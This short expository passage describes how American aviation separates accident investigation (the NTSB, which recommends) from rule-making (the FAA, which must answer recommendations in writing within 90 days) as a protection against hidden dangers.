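One protection is to separate the people who investigate failures from those who write the rules. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't impose them. The Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules and may reject a recommendation, but the government must reply in writing within 90 days. An airline that wanted to hide a rule's dangers would have to influence both bodies, and any refusal to change the rule would be public.
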